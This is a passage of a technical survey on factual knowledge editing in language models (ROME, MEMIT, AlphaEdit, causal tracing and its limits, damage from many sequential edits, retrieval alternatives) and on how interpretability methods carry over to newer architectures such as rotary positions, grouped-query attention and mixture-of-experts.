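Earlier tests of editing often used new answers to which the model already assigned high probability, and checked for side effects on unrelated facts, which edits seldom affect. Meng and colleagues built a harder dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 records. Each record replaces a true object with a false one and includes two rewordings of the prompt and ten prompts about similar subjects. For example, an edit that changes the model's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is should not change its answer about the Louvre.

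Efficacy is the percentage of records in which the edited model gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. Generalisation is the same percentage for the reworded prompts. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about similar subjects for which the edited model still gives the true object the higher probability. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low number lowers it sharply.

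| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
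| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning trained the weights of a single MLP layer on the new statement, and the constrained kind also limited how far each weight could move. Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to similar subjects. The constrained version mostly avoided this but often failed on rewordings. ROME did well both at handling rewordings and at leaving similar subjects unchanged. Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron method raised efficacy on GPT-2 XL only to 28.7.

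These percentages come from a lenient test. An edit counts as a success whenever the model gives the false object a higher probability than the true one, even if the probabilities are only 2 and 1 per cent. ROME's edits usually produced a wider gap, with the false object leading by an average of 62.7 percentage points on reworded prompts in GPT-2 XL.

The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit placing Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL generated text that listed Loch Lomond among the island's surroundings. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from a model edited with ROME with texts from one edited by constrained fine-tuning. They picked ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as the fine-tuned model's, but tended to find them somewhat less fluent.

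### How heads extract the answer

Causal tracing shows where restoring a vector brings the answer back, but not how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model that the model completes correctly. Their account has three steps. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", they are:

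1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token, "Music", with many properties of the company.
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use this information to extract " Apple" from the enriched subject.

To find out when information reaches the last position, they stopped that position from attending to chosen tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject.

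For the first step, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last subject token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, after removing common words. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. Setting ten early MLP outputs to zero reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

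For the third step, they looked at what attention adds to the last position. In 68.2 per cent of prompts, the top token of at least one attention layer's output matched the model's final answer. For MLPs the figure was 31.3 per cent. When they blocked attention to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2 per cent. The heads also did more than copy the subject's most prominent property, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens at the subject's position when it was extracted.

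Some heads seem to store part of the fact in their weights. In 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, applying at least one head's OV circuit to the plain embeddings of the subject's tokens put the answer among the top ten tokens. In these cases, the MLPs are probably not the only components that link subject and answer. The figures are approximate because heads normally read the enriched vectors, not the plain embeddings.

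### Tracing does not tell where to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm the tracing results. Meng and colleagues had tried edits at many layers and tokens, and the edits generalised best at the last subject token around layer 18, close to the peak of the average trace. But the averages could match even if tracing results and edit success were unrelated for individual facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. Their measure of success was the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase:

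$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*)-P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1-P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT edit GPT-J, yet edits within those layers still changed those facts. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

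They also used regression to test how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

This regression exaggerates the contrast, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern in less one-sided comparisons, where they varied the editing method and the goal, for example by erasing or strengthening the true answer instead of replacing it. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The conclusion held when they measured success on reworded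 prompts or similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL.

Causal tracing helped most, by about 3 points, when the task was to fine-tune the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings. This task closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

### What the objection refutes

Hase and colleagues showed that tracing a fact does not reveal the best layer for editing it. Their results also undermine the practice of inferring where a fact is stored from where an edit works. If an edit at layer 6 changes a fact that tracing locates at layer 18, its success is not evidence that the fact was stored at layer 6.

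Makelov and colleagues suggest a reason. They showed that a rank-one weight edit is approximately equivalent to patching a single direction in an MLP's activations. They expect directions that can change the model's answer to exist in any MLP between two components that exchange information, whether or not that MLP recalls the fact. In their experiments on factual recall, patching such directions pushed the model strongly towards a false answer, but the effect disappeared when they patched the MLP's whole activation. ROME could have the same problem, because its search for $v$ accepts any vector that produces the new answer.

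The point also applies beyond facts. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at a given set of locations in a model. In their example, edits at random locations could change the model's behaviour as effectively as training the full model. Researchers therefore need to compare an edit at the supposedly right place with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere.

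The tracing results still stand. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing shows where a model's representations carry information about a fact, and credit it with revealing the role of the MLPs at the last subject token. ROME works better at that token than at others on average, although none of these studies checked whether this holds for individual facts. In their view, tracing shows where the information is during a normal run, which is a different question from where an edit would best alter the output.

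They guess that many layers could store a given fact but only some do. This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle MLPs, but also covers other layers. They also point out that it is surprising that a fact can enter at so many depths, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer a more detailed explanation, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they skipped some layers at the subject's position and substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it did not need the skipped layers. The search skips as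 many layers as it can at each step. In the paper's illustration, it jumps from the embeddings to layer 4, then to layer 8.

Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent ones. Most also had at least one alternative set of layers that was sufficient, usually deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds if it changes any necessary stage of this process, even if the fact is not stored there. The redundancy they found makes this plausible, but confirming it would require editing the stages their method identifies.

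### The choice of layer still matters

ROME edits to later layers of GPT-J generalised worse when He and colleagues tested the method on 100 CounterFact records, although Hase and colleagues' rewrite score could suggest that almost any layer works.

| Edited layer | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 65.6 |
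| 20 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 65.6 |

On questions from another dataset, the drop was much steeper. When He and colleagues edited the first fact in a two-step question and asked for that fact in different words, accuracy fell from 92.5 per cent at layer 5 to 31.7 per cent at layer 20. They suspect that rewording changes the subject's key more in later layers, so the new key no longer matches the edited one.

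Developers of editing methods have drawn different conclusions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats causal tracing as a poor guide to which layers to edit and selects them by their gradients. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), however, reports that in models that answer questions about speech, edits worked better at layers and word positions with stronger average tracing effects. That comparison uses averages, as Meng and colleagues' did, so it does not contradict the fact-by-fact result for GPT-J.

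### Tracing newer models

Later evidence still supports the importance of the last subject token. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found the strongest effects at that token in GPT-J, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. The study traced rules instead of simple facts, and the layers where effects peaked depended on how the prompt expressed the rule. In GPT-J, effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for concrete instances.

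Researchers disagree more about the role of MLPs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are central in GPT-type models but found attention more important in models based on Qwen. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found that attention contributes early in Qwen, but only as a secondary effect. In all four models it traced, the main early site was in the MLPs at the last subject token.

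The exact layer is the least stable result. *Moir* (2026), a study of editing methods, found that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 in the base model to layer 14 in the version trained to follow instructions. Rewording the prompt can also move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced " Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they show that a layer number from a single prompt does not reliably locate a fact.

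In mixture-of-experts models, tracing a fact to a layer does not show which of the layer's experts matter. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored individual experts at the last position of the prompt. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the 128 experts in layer 44 accounted for about half of the layer's average effect. In Mixtral 8x7B, the expert they selected had no more effect than others active in the same layer, and only the pair of experts the router had chosen for the token stood out. They did not test the last subject token, where Meng and colleagues had found the early peak.

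## What happens after many edits

ROME handles a single edit well, but keeping a model up to date would take thousands. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied ROME to GPT-J one fact at a time. ROME worked well up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits, efficacy, generalisation and specificity on CounterFact were all between 50.2 and 50.4 per cent. Each score compares the probabilities of only two answers, and a model that chose at random would get 50 per cent, so the edited model had lost both the old facts and the new ones.

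### MEMIT's batch update

Their alternative, MEMIT, adds many facts in one step. As in ROME's derivation, the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, maps keys to values. Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the existing keys and values, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT treats old and new facts as one least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat WK_0-V_0\rVert^2+\lVert \hat WK_1-V_1\rVert^2$$

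Setting the derivative to zero gives:

$$\hat W\,(K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top})=V_0K_0^{\top}+V_1K_1^{\top}$$

The derivation again assumes that training has made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, so $WK_0K_0^{\top}=V_0K_0^{\top}$. Write $\hat W=W+\Delta$, $C=K_0K_0^{\top}$ and $R=V_1-WK_1$, the gap between the wanted and the current outputs. The old values cancel, which leaves:

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

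Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from sampled keys, as in ROME, and multiply the average by a constant that is typically 15,000. This scale, which cancels in ROME, sets how strongly MEMIT protects old facts. For one new fact with key $k$ and gap $r$, the layer's output changes by:

$$\Delta k=\frac{q}{1+q}\,r,\qquad q=k^{\top}C^{-1}k$$

With the key and covariance from the ROME example, $q=4/3$, so MEMIT makes 57 per cent of the wanted change, whereas ROME makes all of it. If $C$ were ten times larger, MEMIT would make only 12 per cent. Meng and colleagues think this softer fit is why ROME handles rewordings better when there are few edits. (Suresh and Hariharan leave $C$ out of their formula for MEMIT, as they do for ROME, and so wrongly conclude that the method does not protect old facts.)

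MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. In GPT-J it edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a residual stream vector $z$ at the last subject token, after layer 8, that makes the model give the new answer.
2. Starting at layer $\ell=3$, the method edits the MLP so that it supplies a share of the gap between $z$ and the current vector $h$:

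$$\frac{z-h}{8-\ell+1}$$

3. The model then runs again, because a change in one layer alters the keys in all later ones, and the method moves on to the next layer.

Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. If every edit had exactly its intended effect, all six layers would contribute equally.

After one batch of 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J scored 98.9 for efficacy and 88.6 for generalisation, while its specificity fell from 83.5 to 73.7. Fine-tuning reached an efficacy of 99.4, but the model could no longer write usable text.

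### AlphaEdit's projection

New facts usually arrive over time, so in *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits in 20 successive batches. MEMIT still performed fairly well on GPT-J, but on Llama 3 8B its efficacy was 65.7 and its specificity 51.6. Fang and colleagues argue that each update favours the new facts over the old ones and that the damage accumulates.

Their method, AlphaEdit, restricts the update before fitting the new facts. An update leaves the outputs for the old keys unchanged if $\Delta K_0=0$. To build $K_0$, they take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, then compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which are perpendicular directions in the space of keys. If an eigenvector $u$ has eigenvalue zero, then:

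$$u^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}u=\lVert K_0^{\top}u\rVert^2=0$$

No key in the sample has any component along such a direction. With these unused directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, the projection $P=UU^{\top}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. Any update of the form $\tilde\Delta P$ then satisfies $\tilde\Delta PK_0=0$, so the objective no longer needs a term for the old facts:

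$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde\Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde\Delta PK_p\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the update small, and the third discourages changes to the outputs for $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits. The solution resembles MEMIT's:

$$\tilde\Delta P=RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I)^{-1}$$

Suppose keys have three dimensions and the sample contains $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$, so only the third dimension is unused. If the first edit has the key $(1,0,2)$, the update gives each key the wanted change multiplied by that key's dot product with $(0,0,0.4)$. The edited key receives 80 per cent of the change and the two sampled keys receive none. But a key outside the sample, such as $(0,1,1)$, receives 40 per cent.

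The guarantee therefore covers only the edited matrix's outputs for the sampled keys. It is approximate even for those keys, because real eigenvalues are rarely zero and Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. Only the penalty term protects earlier edits, although Fang and colleagues say that these edits "remain unaffected". The table shows efficacy and specificity on CounterFact after 2,000 edits. The last column comes from Suresh and Hariharan's June 2026 reproduction.

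| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.2 / 78.5 | 54.6 / 52.7 | 94.7 / 60.5 | 99.5 / 66.4 | 99.5 / 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 16.2 / 83.1 | 57.5 / 52.1 | 98.6 / 63.6 | 99.8 / 75.5 | 99.8 / 75.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.9 / 89.5 | 64.4 / 49.4 | 65.7 / 51.6 | 98.9 / 67.9 | 99.3 / 69.0 |

AlphaEdit outperforms the other two methods in every comparison, and the scores reproduce closely. But specificity still falls by 8 to 22 points, which means the guarantee leaves out many facts about similar subjects.

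Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce the reported quality of the generated text. On a measure of whether GPT-2 XL's writing fits the new fact, the model scored 39.4 in the original paper and 2.6 in the reproduction. They traced part of the gap to a function in the released code that may misalign prompts of different lengths. Replacing it brought the unedited models closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Either the code has another fault, or editing damages writing in a way that the probability scores do not detect.

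### Newer models and longer sequences

Suresh and Hariharan also ran AlphaEdit on models that the original paper had not tested, again with 2,000 edits.

| Model | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.7 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.8 | 45.3 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

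Qwen2.5 kept more of its specificity than any of the original three models. Gemma 2 ended up near chance. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is Gemma 2's extra normalisation, which rescales the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream. AlphaEdit calculates its edits as if the change reached the stream unscaled. For Phi-3, they suggest that the editing code looks for separate weight matrices where Phi-3 stores several as one. They did not confirm either explanation with an experiment. Phi-3 was already near chance before any edit, so its result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit.

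In the longer test, efficacy after 5,000 edits was between 48 and 49 per cent on all four models. After 10,000 edits, it was still 48 per cent on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B, but had risen to 69 per cent on Llama 3 8B and 98 per cent on GPT-J. The edits were cumulative, so a collapsed model should not have recovered, and GPT-J's scores on general language tasks declined only gradually over the same range. The low efficacy at 5,000 edits may therefore be partly an evaluation error, a possibility that Suresh and Hariharan leave open.

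The damage to Llama 3 8B also appears on several other tests, which makes it easier to believe. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model's score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a text, it fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1.

XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe. Llama 3 8B's score was stable until about 5,000 edits, then dropped sharply to the level of the other models. This drop is the main evidence that editing erodes refusal behaviour. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were never trained to refuse, so they had little refusal behaviour to erode. Because the score combines both kinds of request, it does not show whether Llama began to answer unsafe requests or to refuse harmless ones.

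### A geometric explanation of the damage

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that the damage follows from how activations are distributed. They measure how large an edit's effect is along a direction $k$, compared with the usual size of activations there:

$$R_k=\frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt n}$$

Here $c_k$ is the change the edit causes along the direction, and $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$ is the typical size of the activations over $n$ inputs. A change of 0.01 is negligible where activations are typically around 10, but ten times the usual size where they are around 0.001. If repeated edits shift the activations the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

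The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that activations vary very little along some directions, which the paper calls dimensional collapse. The second is that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and the third is that the low-variance directions stay fairly stable over a short run of edits. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest $\sigma_k$ is over 100 million times the smallest, which supports the first assumption. The third soon fails because the low-variance directions drift quickly as edits accumulate, and Ren and colleagues expect this drift to make the damage worse.

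A large relative change matters only if later layers use that direction, and the mathematics does not show that they do. The paper instead reports correlations between typical distortion and performance on unrelated facts of −0.91 for ROME, −0.73 for MEMIT and 0.03 for AlphaEdit. Distortion therefore did not predict the damage from AlphaEdit, the strongest of these methods. Even the strong correlations are hard to interpret, because distortion and damage could both simply grow with the number of edits. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

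### Scores when the model has to write the answer

Many editing tests use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before the model predicts the next. If the answer is "University of Michigan", the model receives "University of" and only has to add "Michigan", whereas when answering a user it has to generate the whole name itself.

Following a 2025 critique by Yang and colleagues, Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, scored the same edits both under teacher forcing and on answers the model wrote itself. They edited Llama 3.1 8B with AlphaEdit on MQuAKE, a dataset that tests whether edits carry over to questions combining several facts. The model reproduced 91 per cent of the new facts under teacher forcing and 60 per cent when it wrote its own answers. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, the figures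 were 88 and 54 per cent. On reworded MQuAKE questions, however, the two scores were almost equal, at 50 and 51 per cent.

Ren and colleagues also let models write freely and had another language model judge the answers. They compared editing with SCR, a simple retrieval method that stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones into the prompt. The table shows results for a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason, after a sequence of ZsRE edits.

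| Method | New facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated facts | Further inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR beat every parameter-editing method tested. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model scored 8.0 on unrelated facts, about half the unedited model's 15.5. According to the abstract, editing methods "consistently damage core LLM capabilities", but AlphaEdit left mathematical reasoning almost intact after 100 edits.

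Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, reached a similar result with their own retrieval method, LightEdit. A classifier picks the stored facts relevant to a question, and the method lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. If none are relevant, the unedited model answers. LightEdit averaged 0.93 to 0.98 on three datasets, compared with 0.58 to 0.63 for AlphaEdit and less than 0.04 for ROME and MEMIT.

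One of those datasets tests ripple effects, meaning changes to related facts that should follow from an edit. AlphaEdit reproduced 98 per cent of the edits there but scored only 48 per cent on generality and 29 per cent on locality. It still scored slightly higher overall than RECIPE, an earlier retrieval method that needs training, which averaged 0.55. Retrieval also makes each answer slower because the model must process a longer prompt, whereas an edited model runs at its original speed.

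### Questions that take two steps

If an edit makes GPT-J treat the Eiffel Tower as the world's tallest building, the model should also answer "France" when asked which country the tallest building is in. He et al. tested such questions, which chain facts together, in January 2026 with ROME edits at layer 5. GPT-J answered 28.3 per cent correctly when the edit had changed the first fact in the chain and 3.9 per cent when it had changed the second.

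The researchers attribute the difference to the order of the layers. The model has to work out the building before it can look up the country, so if an edit puts the second fact into an early layer, that layer runs before the building is known. Moving the edit to layer 20 raised accuracy on second-fact edits to 10.0 per cent but lowered it on first-fact edits to 3.3 per cent, partly because late edits work less well when the prompt is reworded. The model also tended to give the intermediate answer, "Eiffel Tower", instead of the country. With the edit at layer 5, it did so in 30 per cent of the cases it would otherwise have got right, compared with 3 per cent before editing.

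Redundant Editing, a partial repair, writes the same fact into six layers between 5 and 20. It raised average accuracy from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. All of the gain came from second-fact edits, which reached 39.8 per cent, while first-fact edits fell to 23.3 per cent. Specificity on CounterFact dropped from 76.3 to 17.0, and the model's text became very repetitive.

The prompts in this study encouraged GPT-J to answer without intermediate steps. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead asked edited chat models multi-step questions in the ordinary chat format. They had another language model rate how well the answers agreed with the new facts, and converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.4 unedited and 55.0 after editing with ROME, while Qwen3.5-9B scored 6.4 and 65.8. The edited Qwen model first stated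 the edited fact and then reasoned from it in 81 per cent of its correct answers.

Much of the reported failure on two-step questions therefore comes from requiring the model to combine facts in a single pass. But writing out the steps doesn't always help. Ren and colleagues found that edited reasoning models often returned to the outdated fact while working through a problem.

### Methods that promise fewer side effects

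*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) gives each edit a gate inside one MLP layer. The gate opens only when the layer's input resembles the states it was trained to recognise, and a closed gate leaves the output unchanged. After 839 to 1,301 edits on three models, efficacy was at least 0.955 and locality at least 0.981. But ALOE avoids side effects largely by making edits very narrow, and the models gave the new answer to only 22 to 47 per cent of reworded questions. In one edited Llama model, the average gate activation was 0.86 for the original wording and 0.06 for rewordings.

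Jung, Son and Lim's method, GLIME, trains the model on each new fact together with some earlier edits and examples of good and bad responses. On MQuAKE, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer to 80 per cent of reworded questions after editing with GLIME, compared with 51 per cent after AlphaEdit. GLIME also scored better on unrelated questions, at 0.38 against 0.21. On ZsRE, GLIME did slightly worse than AlphaEdit on unrelated questions, and on multi-step questions it reached only 18 per cent.

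*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) objects to the covariance matrix $C$ that MEMIT inherited from ROME. Rewording a prompt changes the subject's key slightly, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ enlarges that change along directions in which keys rarely vary. This matters most when several edits concern the same subject. In tests of such edits on Qwen2.5 7B, the output shifted by 26.1 on average, while the tolerance was only about 23.3. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4. For separate edits the tolerance was 92.9, so the problem does not explain why single edits fail. The paper argues that $C$ is unnecessary because keys for different subjects are almost perpendicular, but closely related subjects may be an exception.

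### Failures of the method and of the tests

The collapse of ROME and MEMIT on Llama models is a failure of the methods, since it appears even on CounterFact's lenient scores, but it also depends on the model. Li and colleagues found that ROME on Qwen3-8B still had an efficacy of about 0.98 after 839 to 1,301 edits, although its locality was at most 0.20.

The editing method also seems to be why edits spread to other facts about the same subject. When Ye and colleagues asked MEMIT-edited models about a different property of an edited subject, the models ranked the newly inserted answer above the correct one in 70 to 75 per cent of cases. An edit that changed someone's birthplace could affect questions about their employer. This is to be expected when the key represents only the subject.

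Part of this problem comes from the learning rate. ROME and MEMIT search for the new value with a rate of 0.5, which produces vectors far larger than normal ones. AlphaEdit and several other methods kept this setting. Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduced the unwanted answers more than using MEMIT-LTI, a method designed specifically to prevent them.

The practice of scoring edits as text completions suited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are base models. Comparing two probabilities, or supplying most of the answer, made the edits look more usable than they were. On two-step questions, scoring completions made edits to newer chat models look less usable than they were, because it kept the models from writing out the intermediate step. With better tests, the older methods would still fail after long sequences of edits, but the gap between AlphaEdit and retrieval would change by an amount that depends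 on the model.

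## Which findings hold in newer architectures

Researchers who analyzed GPT-2 relied on details of its design that later models have changed. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* how structurally similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are to GPT-2. Both newer models have a residual stream, attention heads and MLPs, but several of these parts work differently, and each change affects a step of the analysis.

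| Part | GPT-2 | GPT-J and Pythia | Common in current open models | Analysis step it alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Learned vectors added to the stream | Rotary, on a quarter of each head's dimensions | Rotary | Reading where a head looks from one QK matrix |
| Normalisation | Layer normalisation | Layer normalisation | RMS normalisation | Folding it into the weights (no mean to subtract, but still a scale to freeze) |
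| MLP neurons | One input vector | One input vector | Gated, with two input vectors | Describing a neuron from its largest activations |
| Keys and values | Separate for each head | Separate for each head | Shared by a group of heads | Ablating one head's keys or values |
| Order in a block | Attention, then MLP | Both at once | Attention, then MLP | Listing a circuit's possible edges |
| MLPs per block | One | One | One, or many experts | Tracing an effect to an MLP |

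### Rotary positions

In GPT-2, a head's QK matrix handles position along with everything else in the stream. A model with rotary positions adds no position vectors to the stream. Each head instead rotates its queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position. It treats its $d$ dimensions as $d/2$ pairs, and pair $f$ turns by $\theta_f$ radians per token:

$$\theta_f = 10000^{-2f/d},\qquad f=0,1,\dots,\tfrac{d}{2}-1$$

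Let $R_i$ be the rotation at position $i$. Before scaling, the attention score is:

$$(x_iW_QR_i)(x_jW_KR_j)^{\top}=x_i\,W_Q\,R_{i-j}\,W_K^{\top}\,x_j^{\top}$$

Rotating forward by $i$ steps and back by $j$ leaves a rotation of $i-j$ steps. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) points out, the rotation therefore depends only on the distance between the two tokens. But the head now has a different QK matrix, $W_QR_{i-j}W_K^{\top}$, for every distance, so no single matrix describes which tokens the head attends to. The rotation does not affect the OV matrix.

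If the query and the key both have the values $(1,0)$ in one pair of dimensions, that pair adds $\cos(\theta_f\,(i-j))$ to the score. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so it adds 1 at distance 0, 0.54 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 3. In a head with 64 dimensions, the slowest pair adds 0.99 even at a distance of 1,000 tokens. A researcher can interpret the slow pairs almost as in GPT-2 but has to choose a distance before interpreting the fast ones. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes earlier work reporting that Gemma-7B uses the fast pairs for heads that attend by position and the slow pairs for meaning.

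Methods that use weights to identify types of attention head may need recalibrating. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) computed a statistic from the QK weights of each head in seven models. By this statistic, the strongest previous-token heads typically ranked in the lowest quarter of heads in models with learned position embeddings, and in the top fifth in rotary models. Rotary models also have no position vectors for a head to copy, which rules out the second form of induction that Olsson and colleagues described in GPT-2.

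### Shared keys, parallel blocks and experts

When heads share keys and values, each head $h$ in group $g$ keeps its own query and output matrices. Leaving out the rotation, its two circuits are:

$$W_{QK}^{(h)}=W_Q^{(h)}\big(W_K^{(g)}\big)^{\top},\qquad W_{OV}^{(h)}=W_V^{(g)}W_O^{(h)}$$

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory during text generation. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists it or a close relative in 96 of 138 designs. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values. Each set serves seven heads, so zeroing its values disables all seven, whereas zeroing one head's output disables only that head.

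In GPT-J and Pythia, attention and the MLP read the same residual stream and add their outputs together:

$$x\leftarrow x+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x))+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

In a parallel model, an MLP cannot use the output of the attention heads in its own block. A parallel model the size of GPT-2 small would have 32,347 possible edges instead of 32,491, because each of its 12 blocks would lack the 12 edges from heads to the MLP.

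In a mixture-of-experts model, patching an activation before the router can change which experts process the token, so the measured effect reflects both the new information and the change of experts. Researchers can separate the two by holding the routing fixed, but this may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

Some models also replace most of their attention layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a model from November 2026 with seven attention layers and 29 layers of a recurrent type called Mamba-3. Mamba layers have no attention patterns to examine. According to Sawant and Krejčí, a Mamba model with 370 million parameters completes names by using convolutions to shift them one position forward and then operating on a hidden state in layer 39. Barez and colleagues list transferring interpretability results beyond transformers as an open problem.

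### What counts as the same circuit

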